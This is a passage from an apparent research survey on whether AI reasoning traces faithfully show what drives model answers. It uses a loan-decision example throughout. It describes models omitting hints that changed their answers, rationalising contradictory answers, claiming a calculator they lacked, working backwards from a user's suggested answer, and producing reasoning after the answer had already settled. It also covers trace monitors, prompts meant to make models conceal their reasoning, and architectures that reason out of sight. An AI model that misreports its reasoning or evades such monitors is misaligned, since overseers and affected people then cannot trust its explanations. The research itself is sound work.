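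Young also ran a rougher keyword count on the traces and the final answers separately. About 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as models suppressing what they have recognised. That seems too strong, because an answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't usually list everything that influenced it. Still, a user who sees only gpt-oss-120b's answer would almost never learn about the hint, even when the raw trace mentions it.

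### Silence, mention and use

Taken together, the evidence on which hints models acknowledge doesn't support a general tendency to conceal. If models were hiding things, they should acknowledge the worst-looking cues least often. Young found roughly the reverse, with the highest rate for unauthorised access and the lowest for consistency with an earlier answer. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Anthropic's result for R1 is more consistent with concealment, since the model acknowledged the more worrying hints at half its average rate.

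Whether a trace mentions a hint can also depend on chance. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many traces for each question and measured how often at least one of them mentioned the hint. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the small model Gemma-3-4b reached nearly 90% with 16 traces, far above its rate with one. Two other models stayed below 50%. Extra samples hardly helped for hints made of black squares or metadata. So some omissions seem to vary from one sample to the next, while other cues almost never appear in the text. Even if another run would have mentioned an applicant's postcode, that is little help to her when she gets one decision from one trace.

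A trace that mentions the postcode can also mislead. Suppose a trace in the bank's test reads "Applicant lives in the north district. Income too low. Decline." A keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement, but the trace presents the postcode only as a detail from the file, and a reader would still think the applicant was declined because of her income. Outside the test, a model that ignores postcodes could write the same sentence, and a monitor that flagged it would raise a false alarm. The bank needs both the changed decision and the trace before it can draw any conclusion about the postcode.

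Training can make traces much more explicit. In one example from Hase and Potts, a model initially deferred to a user's opinion without writing that it was doing so. After training, it first argued for its own answer, "yes", then wrote that it was deferring to the user and answered "no". A reader of that trace could predict how the model would answer if the user had given no opinion. A developer who trains a model directly to mention known hints should still test it with unfamiliar ones, because it might learn to mention only the hints used in training.

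Perhaps the biggest problem with planted hints is that a model can copy the hinted answer without any reasoning, so the test may cover only the cases where traces are least useful. Checking this requires a way to measure what each line of a trace contributes.

### Which lines move the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a line's importance by how much it changes where the model is heading. Let $s$ be the question and all the reasoning so far, and let $a$ be the next step. They let the model finish from $s$ many times, usually 50, and record the share of runs $V(s)$ that reach the same final answer as the original trace. They then do the same with the step included, which gives $Q(s, a)$. The step's contribution, which reinforcement learning researchers call its advantage, is

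$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).$$

The study calls a step consequential if the data give at least a 95% probability that the step changed the chance of the model's eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The second line raised the probability of the eventual answer from about 52% to about 94%, because it led the model to a wrong sign. The first line changed nothing, although the two look equally important.

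Consequential steps are rare, making up 1.8% of the steps in one set of mathematics traces from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out these steps by reading the text, and scored each ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect. Measurement noise limits the achievable score to about 0.6. The best untrained judge scored one-ninth of that on familiar sets of problems. Judges trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on those that ended in a right one.

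This is mildly good news for debugging, since engineers mostly read traces when something has gone wrong. But some of the success may come from easy cases, because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one where the model states its final answer. That step is easy to spot and explains little. The readers were also language models, so we can't infer from the experiment how well experienced engineers would do.

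A step may be needed even if it doesn't change the predicted outcome. If a model would evaluate part of a logical expression correctly every time, writing that part down doesn't change the prediction, but the answer still depends on getting it right. The measure finds the places where a trace could have gone either way, so it can miss other steps the model needed.

Du and colleagues also applied their method to a hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode on, 100 stories in which readers strongly agreed that the narrator had behaved badly, and added a cue suggesting that the narrator was not in the wrong. With the cue, the share of answers agreeing with it rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of traces containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In most cases the answer was close to certain before the model wrote its first line, and even a line that mentioned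 the cue had no effect.

An acknowledgement rate from a hint test is therefore weak evidence about traces in general, because it mostly describes what a model writes when it needs little written reasoning to reach its answer. The loan model might be in that position whenever an application comes from a district it nearly always refuses, so the rate still matters for the applicant. But the bank can't use it to judge how far to trust a trace from a close case.

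### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by planting nothing in the questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models ordinary factual questions in both directions, such as whether one film came out later than another and then the reverse. Answering "yes" to both or "no" to both is a contradiction. They built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to every question from each of 15 models.

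Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When they reversed the question, it wrote that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any meaningful sense, and wrongly answered no again. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each argument looks reasonable, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the order of the names mattered.

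To count as unfaithful, a pair had to meet three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or no on that whole group of questions.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

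In Anthropic's test, the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentioned only a quarter of the hints. The two figures don't conflict, because they have different denominators. Anthropic counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the great majority that showed no bias. A low rate in their test means that contradictions of this type were rare, but it doesn't measure how often the trace would have mentioned the bias when there was one.

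These cases may not all be rationalisation. Reversing a question could lead a model to recall different facts and so give contradictory answers without rationalising. In about half of a typical model's flagged pairs, only the facts changed. In about 18%, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same, which faulty recall can't explain. The team found that some biases were partly detectable inside the model before it began to reason. Their early results overstated the problem, and better filtering of ambiguous questions lowered the range from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%.

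A second experiment used problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem was to find every $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. Its answer, $n = 1$, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination. When shown the step in a fresh conversation, the same model classified it as invalid. For all three developers tested, models with a reasoning mode took fewer such shortcuts than their counterparts without one.

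Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are better for discounting bad outputs than for certifying good ones. The same holds in the loan case, where an obvious error in the trace gives the bank a reason to look again, but a trace without one doesn't show that the decision was sound.

### Results for the newest models

Most of these figures describe models that developers have since replaced. Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026, and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes alongside its models, include a score for unfaithful thinking. The scores consistently show some unfaithful thinking, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's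 in some scenarios. Google DeepMind's safety reports don't cover faithfulness systematically. The developers also measure different things, so we can't rank their models or say whether Anthropic's 25% from 2025 is still typical.

Outside researchers have started to move away from planted hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which according to Davies and Bearman covers 18 frontier models, uses the counterfactual definition. It measures how much more accurately a simulator predicts a model's answers to changed questions when it can read the model's explanation. It concludes that the explanations help. This result is more favourable than those of most hint tests, but the standard is different. An explanation can improve predictions on average and still leave out the one factor that decided a particular case. The bank's traces could pass this test by describing income correctly,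 even if they never mentioned postcodes.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also edits prompts and measures the effect of each edit. It used the results to train two models to predict how such edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, and the improvement carried over to planted hints. This could eventually give a bank a more direct tool than the trace. The bank could ask the model whether a different postcode would have changed its decision, then check the answer by running the file with that postcode.

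### Models trained on false traces

All the tests so far use models that have already been trained. Other experiments change the reasoning traces used in training to find out whether traces have to be correct to help. *Beyond Semantics* compared models trained on 500,000 mazes paired with the correct search steps, steps from a different maze, or only the solution. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using artificial school arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. The table gives the share of problems solved.

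| Training traces | Mazes | Arithmetic, up to 15 operations | Arithmetic, 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9% | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| From another problem | 83.3% | 81.7% | 16.5% |
| None | 10.0% | 87.6% | 18.0% |

Training on irrelevant traces greatly improved performance on the mazes, although the resulting models never produced a valid trace. They scored slightly higher than models trained on correct steps. The gap was larger in an experiment with cave-like mazes, where they scored 95.4% and the models trained on correct steps scored 62.1%.

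On the arithmetic problems, a model that writes reasoning for the wrong problem still gets 82% right, but a model that writes no reasoning does better. Most of the problems were short enough to solve without written steps. On problems with 20 operations, the model with irrelevant traces scored close to the 15% it would get by always answering zero, so the content of the trace mattered once the model needed it. The maze result is real, but it's a poor basis for claiming that the meaning of a trace doesn't matter in general.

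Damaged traces fall in between. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words in the first 30% of sentences and left the rest intact. The resulting model solved 43.5% of the 20-operation problems, far more than with no trace, although none of its traces passed the checker. A trace that fails the checker can still contain steps that the model uses.

Results are also mixed for models that have already learned from large amounts of human text. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that training on long traces with wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on fully correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more, which suggests that the order of an argument mattered more than whether each step was right. Kambhampati and colleagues report a question-answering experiment in which training on incorrect traces even beat training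 on correct ones.

Developers don't usually set out to train on false traces, but rewarding only the final answer can also make valid traces less common. *Beyond Semantics* applied this kind of reinforcement learning to a model already trained on correct search steps in cave-like mazes. The model's success rate rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of solved mazes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

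Correct training data doesn't prevent the problem either. Puduppully and colleagues trained an arithmetic model only on valid traces of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, but at 23 operations, 31.6% did. The researchers warn against applying these numbers to frontier systems because the models are tiny. Still, there was no incentive for concealment, and the traces became less reliable simply because the problems were longer than those in training. A bank that checks its loan model's traces on routine applications shouldn't assume they are equally reliable on unusual ones.

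About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no error in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. For example, suppose a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. To find the number of organs per manatee, a trace should add 18 to the number of glands per manatee. If it adds 18 to the number of manatees instead, the total is the same and every later step still works. Someone checking the arithmetic would find nothing wrong, but the same method would fail for a marsh where those two numbers differ.

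## Tests that look inside the model

Hint tests and edited traces show which changes to the text change the answer, but they don't show the computation behind it, and many different computations could produce the same pattern. If a new postcode flips a loan decision, the model may have learned to disfavor applicants from certain districts, or it may use the postcode to estimate whether the stated income is plausible. The bank would need a different fix for each, and it can't work out which from the number of flipped decisions. Researchers who rely on outside tests can therefore write that a trace departs from the model's "actual reasoning" without defining that reasoning.

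Tests that look inside a model work on its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer for each token. A probe is a small program that learns to read a value from activations, such as the answer the model is about to give. In an intervention, researchers change the activations to see whether the output changes too. An attribution graph shows which internal features produced a particular token. These methods require access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a hosted model would have to ask the developer to run them.

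### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a very simple probe. They gave five small open models two-option questions, such as whether a sentence about a footballer is plausible, and recorded the activation vector $x$ at the last token before the reasoning began. They then averaged these vectors separately for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference:

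$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely a new vector points in the direction of $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The probe's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sport, the AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. On logical deduction it was only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%, which makes sense if the models work out those answers as they write.

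A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, so Cox and colleagues also intervened. At every token the model generated, they added a multiple of $w$ to the activations:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$$

This often flipped the answer, and the reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new one. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then used this to support its new answer. In other cases the premises stayed true, but the answer didn't follow from them. Equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to $w$ flipped fewer answers, which suggests that the flips weren't just caused by general damage to the model.

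The flips don't quite prove that the model had decided in advance. The researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its final answer, and they acknowledge that this may have partly biased its choice of the last word. When they tried the method on one reasoning model, the probe had some success but the intervention rarely changed the answer.

### Three arithmetic traces

A researcher has to tell a probe what to look for, whereas an attribution graph can turn up steps that nobody had thought to test. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. Their method had three stages:

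1. They trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's activations using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a concept that a person can name.
2. For a single prompt, they traced which features activated which others, and which ones finally made the next token more likely.
3. They suppressed or swapped features in the original model to test whether the graph was right.

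For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered Sacramento.

They used the same method to compare three pieces of written arithmetic. In the first, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as the trace implied. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't do directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so Claude seems to have guessed.

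The third case used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the whole problem by hand and gotten 4. Claude's next step after finding the cosine would be to multiply it by 5. The graph showed Claude working backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then wrote down as the value of the cosine. A reader would take that line for an ordinary intermediate result.

Two checks supported this account. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division by 5 moved Claude's response away from 0.8. When the team changed the user's suggested answer, the cosine trace ended at the new number each time, while the square-root trace still reached the correct answer. The second check doesn't look inside the model, so it would have revealed Claude's dependence on the user's suggestion without any graph. The graph also showed which line was false and how Claude arrived at it.

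The evidence that Claude guessed in the second case is weaker, because it rests on the absence of a calculation from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out a computation their method missed, such as favouring certain digits because cosines tend to lie near 1 or −1. Their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't trace why a model attends to one part of a prompt over another, so they couldn't explain why Claude used the user's answer. The three cases show that each kind of trace exists, but they don't show how common each one is.

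### Reasoning after the answer has settled

Research from 2026 gives a better idea of frequency, at least for one kind of mismatch. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on multiple-choice questions. At successive points in each trace they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- An attention probe read the activations so far, having learned which tokens to give the most weight. Simpler probes that read a single token did little better than chance.
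- Forced answering cut the trace short, as in Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named an answer only if the text indicated one.

If the probe is accurate from the start but the monitor becomes accurate only later, the activations contain information before it appears in the trace. Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how fast the two accuracies rise over the trace. A score near 0 means that they rise at about the same rate.

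| Model | MMLU-Redux (easier, mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

One of the easier questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the trace began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, R1 first leaned towards an answer that was right for an older version of the language. At step 38, R1 began discussing the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

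In 215 of 522 R1 traces on the easier questions, the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout. Steps in which R1 backtracked or reconsidered were less than half as common in these traces as in the others, so such a step is some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question. But these steps didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's output, so they're poor evidence of when the model changed its answer.

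Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when it continues after the model has become confident. The term overstates their finding. Their monitor could detect an answer only once the text indicated one, so the gap partly measures how late a model states its answer. A person who already knows the answer and still goes through the other options isn't necessarily pretending. For debugging, it matters more whether the later text could have changed the answer.

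Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested this more directly. They cut traces from three open models after each sentence and measured $p_i$, the model's confidence in the answer it would give if it had to stop after sentence $i$. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

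Google's Gemma 4 often reached this boundary after only 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%. The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics problems. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary. The table gives the share of runs in which the answer stayed the same.

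| Share of numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that text after the boundary has little to no influence on the answer. This conclusion fits the first row better than the second. When half the later numbers were altered, 28% of answers changed even though the earlier derivation was intact, so the model evidently still used the later text to some extent.

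The two teams also disagree about what determines how early a model settles on an answer. Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. The choice of questions may explain some of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, which is the kind of easy question on which Boppana and colleagues found their largest gaps.

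Early commitment may be less of a problem when an answer is wrong. Du and colleagues resampled mathematics responses from Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode, and in 61% of them the correct answer was the likely outcome from the first step onwards. Among responses that ended in a wrong answer, that answer was likely from the start in only 12.4% and became likely gradually in 59%. An engineer investigating a mathematical mistake therefore has a reasonable chance of finding that it developed in the trace.

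### Detectors of unfaithful traces

If the loan model refuses a file containing the branch manager's note and the trace doesn't mention the note, the trace may look the same whether or not the note changed the decision. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to tell such cases apart in three open models, using multiple-choice questions with hints.

Before the model wrote anything, the probes could predict, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, whether the hint would change its answer. Probes applied at the end of the trace outperformed GPT-5 nano, which had read the whole trace. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, another probe identified which option the hint had named with 99% accuracy at the start of the trace, near-chance accuracy in the middle, and 95% accuracy at the end. The hint seems to fade from the activations while the model writes its argument,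 then return as the model settles on an answer.

The comparison with GPT-5 nano gives the probes an advantage, because they were trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of hint and the researchers had removed every trace that openly mentioned a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin also leave open whether the features their probes detect cause the behaviour or only accompany it.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents a more ambitious detector, VERITAS, which follows meaning both through a model's layers and along the trace. It uses a "lens" that translates an activation at any layer into the words that activation makes the model more likely to write. The researchers divided each trace into five parts and compared faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question. For each layer and part, they picked out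 the words that best distinguished the faithful traces. The detector measures how strongly a new trace's activations match these words, where the matches occur and how they change. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to label the trace faithful or unfaithful.

Words about the task, such as "text" and "statement", remained prominent in the faithful traces, and words about checking became more prominent towards the end. In the unfaithful traces, words about explaining and reporting became dominant early. Wang and colleagues report the detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful traces. Guessing would score 0.5. Across five datasets, the detector averaged 0.749 with activations from Qwen3 and 0.737 with activations from Llama 3.1, while the best alternatives averaged 0.655 and 0.644. The scores ranged from about 0.62 on biomedical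 questions to 0.88 on questions with planted hints.

Wang and colleagues got most of these activations by feeding a small open model traces that other models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written. If a bank's model refused an applicant because of her postcode and left no sign of this in the text, a second model reading the text would have nothing to detect. The labels are also indirect. For the planted hints, a trace counted as faithful if the model acknowledged the hint. For the other four datasets, experts judged the traces, and they couldn't have seen inside closed models such as GPT-4o mini.

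A detector with 75% accuracy would also raise mostly false alarms when unfaithful traces are rare. If 40 of a bank's 1,000 traces were unfaithful, a detector that classified 75% of each kind correctly would catch 30 of them and wrongly flag 240 faithful ones, so only one flag in nine would be correct. The flags could still be useful for choosing which files to rerun, and Wang and colleagues recommend treating the results as diagnostic aids instead of ground truth.

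### Turning activations into English

Anthropic has applied a different method to its production models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a short English description and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. According to the critique *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the method recovers about 60–80% of the variation in activations at one layer each of Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

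The method has helped with debugging. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language. The descriptions showed the model treating such a user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. This led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. In another case, Claude ignored the output of a tool the researchers had rigged and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions indicated that it was using a stored answer, and attribution graphs confirmed this.

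According to the critique, a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Suppose a description reads "words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is softening bad news". The first half may be enough for the second copy to rebuild the activation, so the second half could be false with little or no effect on the score. A researcher can check a claim about the prompt against the prompt itself, but there is no such record of what the model was trying to do.

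Tools that answer questions about activations have a similar weakness. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the correct answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, at the point where Qwen3 was already writing "walk". When asked "What answer is this model going to give?", the oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases. When asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?", it was right in 11 of the same 16. This is a small experiment on one question, but an engineer who tried only the first wording would have concluded that the activations contained nothing useful. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns of the opposite error, because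 these tools can give good answers by exploiting shortcuts instead of analysing the activations.

### When the trace and the internal evidence disagree

Every internal method gives only a partial description of the model. A probe finds a pattern that correlates with a label, and an attribution graph describes a replacement model. Internal evidence is therefore better weighed alongside the trace than treated as the truth against which to judge it. Interventions provide the most convincing internal evidence because they test predictions that can fail. If the graph for the Dallas prompt had been wrong, swapping Texas for California would probably not have made the real model answer Sacramento.

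A test that looks inside the model is most useful for checking a trace when their errors have different causes. A trace can be inaccurate because training never rewarded accuracy, and an attribution graph because the replacement model left something out, so agreement between them is unlikely to be a coincidence. Agreement is weaker evidence when the test is a probe trained on the results of hint tests, which may miss whatever those tests miss, or a description written by a copy of the model under investigation.

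Suppose the loan trace gives low income as the reason for the decision, and the decision changes when an engineer suppresses the model's features for income. The engineer then has good reason to treat income as a real cause and to check how the model handled the figure. Income may not be the only cause, since Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they examined, including a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas.

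Now suppose that suppressing the income features does nothing, while suppressing the postcode features turns the refusal into an approval. Correcting the line about income probably wouldn't help. But the engineer may have mislabelled the postcode features or disrupted the model more generally. The easiest check is to rerun the file with a different postcode. If the decision flips, the trace left out a cause that needs fixing. If it doesn't, the internal evidence is more likely to be wrong.

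The mismatch can also be in timing. If a probe predicts the refusal before the model writes the first line of a long trace, rewriting a line halfway through may have no effect, and the engineer should look first at the prompt, the file and the training data. But a confident prediction shows only that the refusal was predictable. To find out whether the reasoning could still have changed it, the engineer can resample from several points in the trace, as Du and colleagues did.

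## How much of the reasoning has to be written down

If a probe can predict a loan refusal before the trace begins, the model may not have needed the trace. For harder tasks, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down intermediate results. The trace must then contain part of the computation, even if training never rewarded it for being accurate. Much of the case for relying on traces depends on this argument, which is getting weaker as newer models solve harder problems without writing down any reasoning.

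### The necessity argument

The argument builds on the view of Korbak and colleagues that a trace is working memory:

1. One forward pass can perform only a limited number of dependent steps.
2. Hard tasks need more dependent steps than that.
3. To solve a hard task, a model must therefore write down intermediate results and read them back.
4. Someone who reads the text can therefore see real parts of the reasoning.

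A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* uses this argument to defend traces against Anthropic's hint tests, since a model can process those hints in one pass. The commenter is more hopeful about traces in cases that need long chains of reasoning, such as a model working out that it should behave well in training to avoid being modified.

We can work out how much a model has to write. If one pass allows $D$ dependent steps and a task needs $S$, the model needs at least $\lceil S/D \rceil$ passes, so before the last one it must write at least

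$$\lceil S/D \rceil - 1$$

tokens. With 60 steps per pass, a task of 1,000 steps takes at least 17 passes and 16 written tokens. That is only about a dozen words, and nothing in the calculation requires them to be meaningful English. The last step of the argument therefore needs separate evidence that models really do write their intermediate results in a form people can read.

### METR's test with harder clues

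METR collected such evidence in August 2025. It repeated Anthropic's hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, then made the clues harder to interpret.

METR first had to rule out guessing. It gave 198 multiple-choice science questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, without any clues, and on the second attempt the model correctly answered 16 of the 52 it had first got wrong. METR therefore switched to difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model solved one of these after receiving a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

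The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to small puzzles. One was a note in a software log giving the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. METR tested whether a model needed to write anything to interpret a clue by asking it for the clue's answer immediately and recording how often it was right. A clue counted as trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time, and as requiring written reasoning if it was right at most 1% of the time. The three types of clue METR copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model.

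METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. A model plausibly failed both to show its steps and to mention the clue in only three runs, and METR isn't certain about those. But by the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. An engineer reading such a trace would see the model count the characters in a Latin phrase but might not learn why.

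METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. Its detection rate was still 99% for trivial clues, so a trace can be informative even when the model didn't need to write it. These rates probably overstate how well the method works, because the runs with clues used problems the model couldn't solve and the runs without clues used problems it could. METR also had to instruct the models forcefully to use the clues, because they otherwise tended to ignore them.

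Specialist prompt writers then spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their reasoning. One prompt had a model talk like a caveman and attribute its answers to trees and stars. The model gave a false source for its numbers but still wrote out the arithmetic, including the remainder when 56,892 is divided by 100. None of the prompts produced low faithfulness on the hard clues by METR's relaxed standard. However, METR didn't train any models to hide their reasoning, and it warns that training might work better than prompts.

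Researchers at Google DeepMind independently reached a similar conclusion using different models. According to a METR post later that month (METR, 2025), they found that a trace is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. The DeepMind researchers studied reasoning that models wrote between tags when prompted, not the traces of reasoning models. METR notes that ordinary output could look more faithful on average, because training rewards models for being informative in it.

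METR determined separately for each model which clues required written reasoning. A clue that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use only by writing out its reasoning might be trivial for a model from late 2026, and the near-perfect result would then no longer apply to that clue. The study therefore supports the necessity argument for tasks beyond a model's no-CoT ability (what it can solve without writing any reasoning), and the number of such tasks varies by model.

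### What newer models can solve without writing

Researchers express no-CoT ability as a time horizon. They estimate how long each problem would take a skilled person, then find the length $h$ at which the model's success rate falls to half:

$$\Pr[\text{model solves a problem that takes a person } h \text{ minutes}] = 0.5$$

In tests that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra's system card, the UK AI Security Institute put Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, more than eight times the 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The minutes measure how long a strong student would need for a problem, not how long the model runs. Without writing any working, Astra can solve about half of the problems that take such a student half an hour.

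The Institute cautions that contamination may have inflated the estimate, because Astra could have recalled the answers to any problems in its training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* offers a partial check, because it used different tasks that go beyond mathematics. It puts the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task, so few were hard enough to show where it fails. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

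A long time horizon doesn't necessarily mean a long chain of dependent steps. A student may spend 25 minutes on methods that fail and then solve the problem in five lines, whereas a model that recognises the right method immediately needs only the five lines. A model's horizon can therefore grow because it knows more shortcuts. But the second set of tests showed that Astra had also become much better at tasks that need serial reasoning. One such task is following a chain of look-ups in a table, such as from A to F, from F to C and from C to K. Broad knowledge is little help with a newly made-up table, so shortcuts probably don't account for the whole increase.

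A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models with reasoning switched off, but OpenAI has no plans to offer customers that setting. Astra also tends to write less when reasoning is on. OpenAI found that Astra's traces revealed less about its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, mostly because they were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. Much of the difference disappeared among longer traces of equal length. It remained in a set of health questions where a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave reasons in its traces that looked independent of that opinion.

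### Recurrent depth

A looped transformer can perform more dependent steps in a single pass because it reuses blocks, a technique also called recurrent depth. If a model has 60 blocks and runs 20 of them three times, each pass allows about 100 dependent steps, and the task of 1,000 steps requires at least 9 written tokens instead of 16.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of Astra's architecture. The method can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, which gives developers a commercial reason to adopt it. Safety experts told the magazine that people could lose the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning sooner because of it.

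To compare such designs, researchers use a measure called opaque serial depth. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes it as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. Redwood wants companies to disclose how much such hidden reasoning their architectures allow.

According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, responded to the reports about Astra by writing that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* infers from this that OpenAI probably kept the number of loops below the practical maximum, but still regards the design as a step towards models that do more of their reasoning out of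 sight.

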